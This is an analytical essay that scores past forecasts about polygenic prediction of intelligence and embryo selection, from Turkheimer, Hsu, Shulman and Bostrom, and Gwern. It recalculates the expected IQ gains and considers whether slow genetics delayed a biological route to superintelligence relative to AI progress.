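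In *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), Turkheimer argued that the "gloomy prospect" was true, meaning that the environment clearly mattered but no one could break its influence down into separate causes. Genes and shared upbringing left about half the differences among siblings unexplained, and researchers had spent years trying to trace the rest to measurable differences in how parents, friends and schools treated each child. In a review of 43 such studies, those measured differences explained a median of less than 2% of the variance.

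Turkheimer expected the search for genes to go the same way. A gene affects behaviour only through a long chain of interactions with other genes and with the environment, and people partly choose their environment according to what they have already become. Researchers who apply simple statistics to such a process will still find small associations, but these will "change unpredictably from one experiment to the next". He predicted that it would "prove rare indeed" for such findings to add up to "replicable and cumulative genetic models of development", and that the more complex the behaviour, the less likely this would be.

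Turkheimer's forecast was the most accurate for the next decade. Plomin and Crabbe predicted the same year that psychology would soon be awash in genes, but the findings on *COMT*, *BDNF* and *CHRM2* matched Turkheimer's forecast instead.

Turkheimer then made a forecast that was easier to check in *GWAS of Educational Attainment*, which seems to be the post that Hsu answered in February 2013. He noted that a score built from all the SNPs explained 1.7% of the variance and would predict newborns' intelligence much less accurately than their parents' income would. Larger samples might push some individual SNPs past the significance threshold, but he did not expect larger samples to improve the score, since it already included every SNP.

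This was a mistake about how polygenic scores work. Adding people makes the weights in such a score more precise, even though it doesn't add SNPs, and in a small GWAS the weights are mostly noise. Today's scores explain 12% of the variance in g, which is slightly better than parents' education, which explains about 9% of the variance in children's intelligence according to Plomin and von Stumm. Testing a brother or sister still gives a better prediction. Siblings' IQs correlate at 0.47 in the studies Hsu cites, so one sibling's score explains about 22% of the variance in the other's.

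### Did thousands of hits refute Turkheimer?

People who hold this view can cite the words "replicable and cumulative". Genetic associations with schooling have replicated, and larger samples have yielded more of them and more accurate polygenic scores, even though staying in school is among the most complex behaviours.

Turkheimer's defenders can answer that he was talking about models of *development*, and that nobody has such a model. He never denied that genes correlate with behaviour, and wrote in 2000 that "of course there are" such correlations. He even suggested that the additive effects of genes might be the predictable part of human development, and also the least interesting part. A polygenic score is a sum of additive effects. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* points out that a score can predict even if many of its variants are not causes, so a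 more accurate score need not reflect better understanding.

Hsu largely agrees with Turkheimer about explanation. In his 2013 reply he called Turkheimer right to be cautious, and thought we might not understand in detail how the genetic program builds a brain "for some time to come". He was optimistic only about prediction. Years later, in The Latecomer's *The Future of Intelligence*, he said that prediction requires only correlation, whereas editing requires a map of causes. Turkheimer had been unimpressed by the distinction between prediction and explanation, objecting in *Realism and Gloom* (2013) that Hsu's equation "isn't much of a model" because it expresses only that genes somehow make identical twins alike, which everyone already knew.

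Turkheimer later wrote that events since 2000 "have borne me out", because the work had proved much harder than anyone expected (*Welcome to the Gloomy Prospect Blog*). That is too generous to his forecast. The work was much harder than Plomin expected in 2000, but Turkheimer had predicted findings that would rarely replicate or accumulate, and GWAS findings have replicated and accumulated. The part of his forecast about development still stands, and it was already in his original sentence.

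More recently, in *Is Tan et al. The End of Social Science Genomics?*, Turkheimer writes that the genetic variation that mattered in early GWAS was all between families, not within them. The study named in his title, a family-based GWAS of 34 traits, suggests that this objection is strong for schooling scores but weaker for intelligence scores.

Even an effect that survives a comparison of siblings explains little by itself, because genes always act through an environment. Researchers at King's College London, where Plomin works, make this point in *What do polygenic scores really predict*. A comparison of siblings would give the same result whether a variant raised test scores by helping neurons grow or by making a child enjoy reading in a country with good libraries.

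Turkheimer gave no numerical threshold for judging his forecast wrong. His wording in 2000 suggests it would be wrong if researchers could trace a good share of the variants for intelligence through brain development to differences in ability, and if that account held up in new samples and different environments. One such success for a simple trait would not refute him, because he said only that such successes would be rare. A success for intelligence would be hard to reconcile with his forecast, because he expected the most complex behaviours to be the least likely to be explained this way.

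The optimists' forecasts about prediction are easier to disprove. Hsu's original forecast is wrong if someone gives a million people a good test, analyses their DNA, and gets a genetic score that explains only 20% or 30% of the variance in g. His 2021 version could still be right if the score explained 30%, but not if it explained 15%.

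## What did writers on superintelligence assume about the genetics?

Writers on superintelligence cared about these forecasts because choosing between embryos requires a genetic predictor. Most of them expected a good one fairly soon, and hedged more about stem cells, public opinion and whether smarter people would make the world safer. They were roughly right about when companies would start selling embryo selection for intelligence, but the predictors are much weaker than the one they assumed in their best-known estimate.

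### A recipe that took the genes as known

In 2009 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented a web application called The Uncertain Future. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explain in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* that users entered their own probabilities for events such as nuclear war or the end of progress in computer chips, and the program turned these into a range of dates for human-level AI. Users also had to consider whether enhanced human intelligence would speed up science. Because users supplied the probabilities, the application made no forecast of its own about genetics, but its explanatory pages contained several assumptions about it.

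The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes an early description of iterated embryo selection, which the reference page *Iterated embryo selection* credits to Carl Shulman, later a research fellow at MIRI. In this version, the process would start with stem cells from at least four donors, and perhaps hundreds, who together carried all the desired variants. The description cites a group of experts who expected eggs and sperm to be made from stem cells between 2013 and 2018, but it gives no similar forecast for when the variants would be found.

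The example was a child with brown hair, green eyes and no sign of a particular genetic disease. Such traits require reading only a few known genes. The description gave a price of $0.002 per letter for sequencing and less than a dollar per embryo for reading all the necessary genes. A dollar would buy only 500 letters at that price. Reading the 10,000 variants that Hsu later thought affected intelligence would have cost at least $20, even if a laboratory could read single letters on their own. Cheap chips soon made the price unimportant, but finding out which letters to read was a harder problem.

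In *Question 9*, the part of the application about enhancing intelligence, users read that embryo selection relied on existing technologies and "well-understood biology". They then had to estimate when sequencing a whole genome would cost less than $1,000. The sequencing price was a poor guide to when selection would work, because it had fallen to about $1,000 by 2014, when the best genetic scores still explained only 1–2% of the differences in intelligence.

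A follow-up question, about how quickly researchers would learn which genes make people good scientists, came with better information. The notes beside it cited the 2008 scan by Plomin's group, in which no SNP explained more than 0.4% of the variance. According to the notes, finding a substantial share of the relevant variants might take the genomes of hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and some variants would be too rare to detect statistically. This assessment came four years before Hsu guessed a million, and it has held up very well. The notes were far more speculative about the benefits, suggesting that scientists selected as embryos might be 100 or even 1,000 times as productive as ordinary ones.

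### What choosing the best of ten embryos can achieve

Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the most influential estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). If a couple had ten embryos and implanted the one with the highest predicted IQ, they would gain an average of 11.5 points over picking one at random. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that this figure came from a simulation of ten million couples, but one can get it from a short formula:

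expected gain = s × i

Here s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos, and i is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos lies above average. If predicted IQs follow a normal curve, i averages 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom set s at 7.5 points, which gives 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points, for ten embryos, so their table is correct on its own assumptions.

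The important assumption is that siblings' genes give their IQs a standard deviation of 7.5 points. IQ has a variance of 225 (15 squared). If heritability is 50%, genes account for 112.5 of that, and about half of the genetic variance, 56.25, occurs among siblings. The square root of 56.25 is 7.5. The estimate therefore requires a predictor that captures every additive genetic effect, explaining 50% of the variance in the population through direct effects alone. Hsu had suggested that accuracy to MIRI in 2013. *Choose the best of your virtual children* calls 7.5 conservative as a measure of how much siblings differ, because the standard deviation might be from 7 to 11 points. But it is very optimistic about how much of that difference a DNA test would detect. Shulman and Bostrom presented the gains as maximums, which people who quote the 11.5 often fail to mention.

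For a weaker score,

s = 15 × b ÷ √2

where b is the score's effect between siblings, in standard deviations of IQ for each standard deviation of the score. The division by √2 is there because the score, too, varies only half as much among siblings as in the population, measured in variance. If a score explains 4.9% of the variance through direct effects, b is the square root of 0.049, or 0.22, and the best of ten embryos gains 15 × 0.22 ÷ 1.41 × 1.54, or 3.6 points. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, made similar calculations for imperfect scores in 2016. The table applies the formula to the main estimates of how well a score can work.

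| Predictor | Standard deviation among siblings (s) | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the variance (Shulman and Bostrom's ideal case) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 33% (Gwern's estimate for all common SNPs) | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 14% (Howe and colleagues' estimate for siblings) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Sibling effect of 0.36 (Herasight) | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 4.9% (Gusev's figure for current scores) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
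| Sibling effect of 0.15 (Lin and colleagues) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The gain from embryo selection is proportional to the square root of the variance explained, so a score that explains a tenth as much variance as the ideal one still gives nearly a third of the gain. Each additional embryo helps less, and going from ten to a hundred raises the gain by only about 60%.

All these figures assume that every embryo is healthy and would become a child if implanted, and that the parents care only about IQ. They also assume that the score works as well in embryos as it did in the adult or child siblings researchers tested it on.

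Gusev's figure of about 6 points for the 14% case came from simulating 100 families with ten embryos each. In The Infinitesimal, Gusev compares this with the difference of roughly 8 points between one person's IQ scores on two sittings of a test. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that parents could notice the benefit in their own child, but it isn't evidence against the benefit itself, because testing errors average out over many children and a gain from selection would not.

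### Five to ten years

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that selection for modest enhancement "may become feasible within five to ten years", or between 2019 and 2024. Scoring this forecast requires deciding whether "feasible" means that someone sells the service or that it works.

In 2018 Genomic Prediction, the company Hsu had co-founded, announced a test to flag embryos likely to have very low intelligence, but it would not rank the others. According to Gwern, the first baby selected with a polygenic score was born in mid-2020, and the selection was based on disease risks. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was charging couples up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and advertising gains of more than six IQ points. It had already worked with more than a dozen couples. Heliospect later became Herasight, which began selling openly in 2025, as did a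 competitor, Nucleus Genomics. So parents could pay to select embryos for higher intelligence by 2024 at the latest, just inside the forecast period.

A company could have sold a score in 2013, when it would have predicted almost nothing, so the sale of a test doesn't prove that it works. Astral Codex Ten stresses that companies need to test their scores on siblings. The first large sibling study of cognitive ability appeared in 2022, and Herasight published its own validation later. Selecting among ten embryos gains 2 to 4 points according to the academic results and about 6 according to Herasight's, or 7.5 if its correction for noise in the test is right. The forecast was right about the date. It was also right about the result if one reads it as written, without the figure of 11.5, because any of these gains is "modest".

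The blogger who reported the estimate in 2016 made a stronger claim. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children*, selection would catch on only with a model that could predict IQ from a genome "with tight accuracy". Researchers had not yet identified the relevant genes, but the blogger wrote that this "should change within five to ten years", assuming that accurate prediction would arrive along with the genes. By 2026 researchers had found 620 variants, but the typical error of a predicted IQ was still about 14 points.

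Shulman and Bostrom expected selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects on society over the next 50 years, unless scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. Public opinion was also uncertain, since surveys had found that only 13–28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. *Iterated embryo selection* reports their reply that IVF had been about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and became much more popular afterwards. It is too early to tell whether opinion of embryo testing will change in the same way. Regulators have done little to slow sales of embryo tests in the United States. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, call the technology dangerously underregulated. They quote Hsu as saying that parents will be interested in a test that makes a child three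 times as likely to get into MIT.

### Whose million was it?

MIRI had a reason to want a forecast. In *New Paper*, its 2013 announcement of Shulman and Bostrom's preprint, it wrote that iterated embryo selection might be the only way of enhancing intelligence, apart from copying whole brains into computers, with effects large enough to matter for AI. MIRI wrote that the technique might substantially change the odds that someone would build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest, before anyone built a more dangerous kind.

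MIRI did not know whether the odds would rise or fall. Smarter people might be wiser and more careful, but they might also speed up AI in general more than the work on making it safe, because general AI research is easier to divide among many people. On the genetics, Muehlhauser consulted Hsu, who said he had no particular insight into making eggs and sperm from stem cells but was "confident" that selection for traits such as g would be possible.

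Hsu supported this with results from animal and plant breeding, including a shift of 30 standard deviations in corn. Those results are good evidence that a population contains enough genetic variation for very large changes, but weaker evidence that selecting on a genetic score could produce them. Corn breeders grow and measure each generation, so they find out when selection has stopped working. In iterated embryo selection, no embryo would develop into a person until the last round, so an error in the score could accumulate unnoticed through the earlier rounds.

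Bostrom took the idea to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *SRG 4*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, its section on biological cognition claims that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who had ever lived, and that biological enhancement would probably succeed after enough incremental progress. That forecast depends on continued progress in existing technologies and has no date by which it could be proved wrong. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom called enhancing human biology first "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence, but did not expect it to let people keep up with the machines. His argument needed biology only to make people better at preparing for AI.

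The book also discussed "spell-checking" a genome, or removing the many small mutations that everyone carries. This avoids the need to know which common variants raise intelligence, but still requires knowing which mutations do harm. Geneticists still know few of these, so correcting the known ones would help some carriers a lot but do little for most people.

The reading group's notes show how much of the optimism about prediction depended on a few sources. They cite a study that attributed about half the variation in fluid intelligence to common variants, and report that existing scores predicted 1–2%. Their only estimate of how many people it would take to close the gap is Hsu's "very rough" figure of a million. They also link to Hsu's talk at Google and his interview with Muehlhauser, and a commenter recommended one of Hsu's papers as background for the chapter. Hsu had relied on the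 same heritability study, so his forecast was not an independent reason for optimism, though a reader could easily have taken it as one. The study's estimate turned out to be too high by about a factor of two.

There was little else to cite, and Hsu had at least given reasons for his number. A careful writer could still have calculated the gain if common variants explained 25% of the variance instead of 50%. By the formula above, selecting among ten embryos with a perfect score would then gain 8.2 points. That would still have supported the case for embryo selection, and it would have given readers a better idea of how uncertain the 11.5-point estimate was.

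### How quickly LessWrong expected better predictors

In the 2013 LessWrong discussion *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, readers discussed a paper by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who believed it was the first to propose using iterated embryo selection for reproduction. A commenter objected that MIRI had described the possibility in 2009 and that the analysis was a few years older still. One participant expected ordinary embryo selection to become cost-effective within a few years.

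Another commenter that year forecast that bigger genetic studies would multiply the impact of embryo selection "by at least several fold over the decade". Larger samples did help, but by less than that. Scores in 2013 explained about 2% of the variance in unrelated people, and the best academic ones now explain 12%. The gain from selection grows with the square root of the variance explained, so this sixfold increase should have raised it about two and a half times. Between siblings the rise may have been much smaller. If the 2013 score had been as accurate between siblings as in unrelated people, choosing among ten embryos would have gained 2.3 points, compared with 2.4 to 3.6 on the academic estimates for later scores. Herasight's result of 5.9 comes closest to the forecast, but it came after the decade had ended.

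Some readers doubted that adding up variants could work. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one complained that biologists looked for single genes with independent effects, even though each gene's effect depends on a person's other genes. Others replied that additive effects accounted for most of the heritability, and pointed to a new study in which about 9,500 SNPs explained 29% of the variance in height. The sceptic suspected that anyone who searched millions of SNPs could find 9,500 that fitted so well by chance. Another reader answered that the same search in only a few thousand people would have explained almost none of the variance.

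The optimists were closer to the truth. Chance associations can make a score look accurate in the people used to build it, but they don't help it predict height in anyone else. Scores for height and schooling have continued to predict those traits in new samples, and have become more accurate as the studies have grown. The lack of dominance effects in the 2022 study of schooling also supports the optimists, though it does not rule out interactions between different genes.

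### From ten embryos to one baby

Gwern took Shulman and Bostrom's estimate and asked what a couple at a real clinic would get. Using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. But typical IVF patients have around five embryos, and some of those have abnormal chromosomes, do not survive freezing, fail to implant or end in miscarriage. If the best embryo is lost, the parents have to use the second or third best. When Gwern modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

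In the clinic, patients therefore lost at least three-quarters of the benefit. With Herasight's score, which gives about twice the gain of the 2016 score, the same patients could expect to gain roughly 0.8 to 1.3 points. Couples with many healthy embryos would do much better than this average, and are probably the most likely to pay for a test.

Gwern estimated that embryo selection would cost people already having IVF $1,500 plus $200 per embryo. The average couple would lose $358 at the lowest value Gwern considered for an IQ point and gain $6,230 at the highest. A better genetic score could make selection worthwhile even at the lowest value, if it came from a genetic study of schooling in more than 237,300 people. Geneticists had far exceeded that number by 2018. But scores for schooling lose about half their effect between siblings, so sample size alone was not enough to show that selection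 had become worthwhile at that value.

Gwern did more independent work on the genetics than the other writers, though Gwern's pooled estimate that common SNPs explain 33% of the variance in intelligence was still higher than geneticists now accept. Gwern also expected that simple embryo selection would never raise a trait by more than about half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, and would barely affect society because few people would go through IVF for it. Both forecasts look sound so far.

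The estimates for more advanced methods are less convincing. Gwern suggested that turning skin cells into eggs could give a couple 500 embryos to choose from, and a gain in intelligence of one to two standard deviations. The best of 500 lies about 3.04 standard deviations above average. A score that captured all of the variance Gwern attributed to common SNPs, 33%, would give a gain of 18.5 IQ points, or 1.2 standard deviations. Herasight's score would give 11.6 points. A gain of two standard deviations would require a score that explained 87% of the variance, which is more than almost any estimate of heritability allows.

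Gwern judged existing scores to be adequate for iterated selection, because small gains add up over repeated rounds, and expected the laboratory work to take more than ten years. Shulman and Bostrom had put the limit for five rounds of choosing the best of ten at 65 IQ points. With a score that explains 4.9% of the variance, the limit would be about 20 points, and with Herasight's about 33, if the score remained equally accurate throughout. Its accuracy would probably fall, because each new generation of eggs and sperm separates some of the SNPs in a score from the nearby variants that affect intelligence. After several rounds, laboratories could be selecting partly for markers that are no longer linked to those variants. A score that is adequate for one round may therefore become inadequate over ten, unless researchers identify more of the causal variants first.

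## Did slow genetics delay the biological route to superintelligence?

Slow genetics could delay the biological route only if everything else was ready, and most of it wasn't. Ordinary embryo selection for intelligence began about eighteen years later than Plomin had hoped in 2000, mainly because of the genetics. But ordinary selection makes people only slightly brighter, which falls short of superintelligence. Iterated embryo selection might go much further, but it requires human eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Faster genetics would not have provided those, or shortened the roughly twenty years the children would take to grow up.

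### The bottlenecks

| Requirement | State in late 2026 | Would better genetics have hastened it? |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic predictor | Scores explain 12–16% of the differences in ability | Yes |
| Many embryos | About five for a typical IVF patient | No |
| Eggs and sperm from stem cells | Early human cells, none of them mature | Only by attracting money |
| Evidence of safety and benefit | No adult test scores from selected children | Yes, for ordinary selection |
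| Legal permission | No specific rule in the United States, tight limits in most other large IVF countries | A little |
| Willing parents | A third to a half of Americans approve | Probably |
| Time to grow up | About 22 years to start skilled work | No |

Only the predictor depends entirely on genetics, and companies keep announcing better ones. With Herasight's score, described in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a couple choosing among ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points. In September 2026 its competitor Nucleus Genomics published a model that it says explains about 19% of the differences in ability within families. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company expects a gap of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo would be half that,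 about 7.2 points. The same month, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

Embryo selection is limited by the number of embryos available, which a better predictor does not increase. The parents of the first child selected with a polygenic score used donor eggs and started with 16 embryos. Center for Genetics and Society's *The First Polygenic Risk Score Baby* reports that Genomic Prediction analysed six of these and that the father chose from four finalists. Hsu told The Latecomer that even a billionaire with 300 frozen eggs and perfect predictors would have to make trade-offs between traits, because the embryo with the best genes for intelligence is unlikely to be the best in other ways.

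Nobody can yet check the predictions against the adult IQs of selected children. Ishii (2026) points out in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that confirming a complex trait takes much longer than confirming that a child has escaped a single-gene disease. Ishii also notes that laboratories test cells from the outer layer of the embryo, which becomes the placenta, and that these may differ genetically from the inner cells that become the child.

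A trial of embryo selection would not need to be very large. If researchers compared selected children with children from randomly chosen embryos, about 100 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of six IQ points. Detecting a gain of three points would take about 400 in each group. Faster progress in genetics would have helped, because children selected as embryos in 2006 would be adults by now and researchers could test them.

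Professional and legal objections depend only partly on accuracy. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents fertility specialists, concluded that evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic embryo tests, and said clinics should use them only in supervised research (ASRM, 2025). Its opinion concerns disease and rules out selection for non-medical traits altogether, so a more accurate IQ score would not remove the objection. But the opinion is advisory, and American law has no specific rule on embryo testing.

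Ishii compared ten countries with large IVF industries. The United Kingdom explicitly outlaws polygenic tests of embryos, partly because it considers the science too weak. China, Japan, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and Spain probably don't permit them either, and Russia might allow them for some diseases. Better genetic science would have weakened Britain's scientific objection, but most of these countries limit embryo testing to serious disease or abnormal chromosomes. China restricts testing too, although Miller had expected it to overtake the West through eugenics. Its clinics carried out more than 1.1 million IVF cycles in 2019, so a change in its guidelines would affect many embryos.

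Parents may be less of an obstacle than Shulman and Bostrom feared. When they wrote, surveys put approval of testing embryos for intelligence at 13–28%. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reports that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported screening for health conditions and about a third supported it for traits unrelated to disease. Ishii cites surveys in which half of respondents accepted screening for intelligence. These surveys asked different questions, so they don't prove that opinion has shifted. Jonathan Anomaly, one of Herasight's founders, says the outrage the company expected in 2025 never came (*Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, SynBioBeta). More accurate scores would probably have attracted more parents, but they might also have alarmed legislators sooner.

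### How close are human eggs and sperm from stem cells?

In 2016, Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues became the first to turn mouse skin cells into eggs entirely outside the body, by first reprogramming them into stem cells. The eggs produced healthy, fertile pups. The experts cited in The Uncertain Future had expected eggs and sperm from stem cells between 2013 and 2018. That was about right for mice, but human cells have proved much harder.

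In June 2026 Conception, an American company, announced the first early human eggs made from stem cells. Its staff reprogrammed blood cells, then grew some into the precursors of eggs and others into the helper cells that surround eggs in an ovary. Together these cells formed tiny artificial ovaries. The precursors began meiosis there, the cell division that leaves an egg with one set of chromosomes instead of two, and some formed follicles, the units in which eggs grow. Conception acknowledges in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it still has to grow the eggs to maturity. After that, someone would have to fertilise them and show that the embryos are healthy.

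Laboratory-made sperm are at a similar stage. In August 2026 a team led by Kotaro Sasaki at the University of Pennsylvania reported turning human skin or blood cells into early-stage sperm cells, the most advanced stage anyone has reached, according to Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026). The method still requires mixing the human cells with supporting cells from developing mouse testes and transplanting the mixture into living mice, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. Some of the human cells began meiosis, but none matured fully. In *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (November 2026), Delange still considered it too early to sell laboratory-made sperm.

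In 2025, a team in Oregon took a different approach, putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs to make eggs that could be fertilised. Hayashi told Science News that the technique was "too inefficient and high risk" for immediate use in clinics, and the team expected to need at least another decade, according to Discover Magazine. Since each attempt uses up a donated egg, the method would not supply the hundreds of eggs that large-scale selection requires.

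A user of the forecasting website Metaculus, emilowk (2021), in *When will we see the first live birth*, asked when someone would have a baby from human eggs or sperm made in a laboratory. The forecasters' central estimate is March 2032. The same page lists two related forecasts:

| Event | Central estimate | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baby from eggs or sperm made from stem cells | December 2033 | April 2029 to April 2039 | 72 |
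| First baby selected with a polygenic score from a batch of at least 50 eggs | October 2034 | September 2028 to May 2043 | 38 |

*Iterated embryo selection* gives earlier estimates of 2036 and then 2033 for the stem-cell baby, so forecasters have become a little more optimistic since the first one. A single healthy baby would still fall well short of what iterated selection requires, because laboratories would have to repeat the cycle several times without damaging the DNA or the chemical marks that control it, and show that several rounds were as safe as one.

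Knowing the genes for intelligence would not have solved any of these problems. Conception and Sasaki's group are trying to treat infertility, and their work would be just as useful to patients if intelligence had no genetic component.

### Three timelines

The delay from slow genetics depends on which forecast it is compared with. The timelines below allow a year or two between a usable predictor and the first birth, and 22 years from birth to skilled work, though people are often closer to 30 when they become independent researchers. The gains are for couples who have ten healthy embryos and choose among them only by IQ.

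| | Genes found by 2005 | Hsu's predictor by 2024 | Actual course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 50% | 65% | 12–16%, less between siblings |
| First children selected for intelligence | 2007 | 2025 or 2026 | About 2025 |
| They reach 22 | 2029 | 2047 or 2048 | About 2047 |
| Average gain | 11.5 points | 13 points | 2 to 7 points |
| IQs above 145 per 10,000 selected children (14 without selection) | About 70 | About 80 | 20 to 45 |

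The first timeline assumes that Plomin and Crabbe were right in 2000 to expect researchers to find the genes within a few years, and that about fifty genes accounted for the whole heritability of intelligence. Clinics already tested embryos for single-gene diseases, so they could then have offered a test of fifty markers fairly soon. No amount of funding could have produced this timeline, because those fifty large effects don't exist.

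The second timeline could not have happened quite as Hsu described it either, since common variants cannot explain 65% of the differences in intelligence. It is still useful because its dates almost match the real ones. Companies were already selling a weak predictor by 2024, without waiting for an accurate one. Compared with Hsu's forecast, then, slow progress in genetics reduced the gain for parents by at least half but caused hardly any delay.

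More realistically, a donor could have paid for Hsu's crash programme in 2014. If it had collected DNA and reliable test scores from a million people by 2017, companies might have sold a genetic score that year that was about as accurate as today's, or somewhat better. The first children selected with it would have been born in 2018 and would reach 22 in 2040, about seven years before the actual first selected children will.

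None of these timelines leads to superintelligence. If 10,000 couples a year had used the fifty-gene test from the start, each with ten healthy embryos, about 70 of their children each year, instead of 14, would have had IQs above 145. About 5,000 children born in the United States each year reach that level without selection, so the extra 56 would be an increase of about 1%. Typical IVF patients have fewer embryos and lose some of them, so the real increase would be smaller.

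Iterated selection could have a much larger effect, but it starts later in all three timelines. Suppose the first baby from stem-cell eggs or sperm is born in December 2033, as the Metaculus forecasters expect, and a laboratory immediately begins five rounds of selection. Advocates assume that each round would take six months or less. The first child would then be born in about 2037 and reach 22 in 2059. The date would be the same even if geneticists had known every relevant variant since 2005.

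### What AI can already do

The 22-year-olds in these timelines were supposed to speed up science, and AI already does. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got the final answer right on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

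AI also contributes new ideas. In November 2026, three computer scientists published a fast method for finding the links with the smallest total weight that connect a network, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes them as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they checked and simplified the work.

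AI systems also improve much faster than human generations can. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal data from the AI company Anthropic to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

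Even if geneticists had found fifty genes by 2005, the oldest selected children would now be 19. A selected child could be 22 by the end of 2026 only if the parents had chosen the embryo by early 2004. The first children actually selected for intelligence are still toddlers.

### Could better genetics have changed the order?

One view is that the biological route was already behind AI because children take so long to grow up. Hsu agreed in the interview with The Latecomer that AI might outpace genomics, though he had more reason than most to hope otherwise. He thought people might hand over almost all science to artificial minds "relatively soon, in the next hundred years". Judging by the research of 2026, that timescale was far too long.

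This view is easier to defend now than it was in 2000 or 2014. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reported surveys in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. On that schedule, people selected with a fifty-gene test would have worked for about a decade before human-level AI arrived. But a child selected in 2014, when the book came out, and born the next year would turn 22 in 2037, only three years before the experts' date and probably before finishing a doctorate.

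The opposing view is that a strong early predictor would have drawn money and talent into the field and sped up everything else. Even today's weak scores have attracted investors, which is some evidence for this view. Founders Fund, an investment firm linked to Peter Thiel, has backed Nucleus, according to Radar Digital. A strong predictor would also have made extra embryos more valuable. With the fifty-gene test, raising the number of embryos from ten to fifty would have increased the gain from 11.5 points to about 17. Investors would have had good reason to pay for more eggs in 2007, and some biologists might have moved into the field.

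But money would have had to speed up the research by an implausible amount. If it had brought the first baby from stem-cell eggs or sperm forward by a decade, to the end of 2023, the first children born after five rounds of selection would arrive in about 2027 and turn 22 in 2049. For iterated selection to have produced 22-year-olds by now, laboratories would have needed to make working human eggs and sperm from stem cells by about 2001, some fifteen years before anyone made mouse eggs entirely outside the body.

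A weaker version of this argument is more plausible. Hsu says some AI researchers have told him that smarter people might have a better chance of solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A small group of very able people could matter a lot in a young field. But with the fifty-gene test, they would only start work in 2029, and they might choose to build more capable AI rather than work on safety. Better genetics could have changed the order only if it had also led people to hold AI back until the children grew up.

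A third view is that the biological route still matters if AI stalls or governments slow it down. The delay would have to last about two decades for today's toddlers who were selected as embryos to start work, and more than three decades for the first children of iterated selection. Those toddlers would also add little, since there are few of them and their expected gains are modest.

In such a slow world, genetics could become the bottleneck. Once laboratories can make eggs and sperm cheaply, how much iterated selection can achieve will depend on how accurate the score is and how well it holds up over several rounds. Geneticists would also need to find many more causal variants, as they would for gene editing. *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* (Dattaro, 2026) says American scientists have tried gene editing only on embryos not meant for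 pregnancy. But if the Metaculus forecast is right, slow progress in genetics could not delay anything until about 2033.
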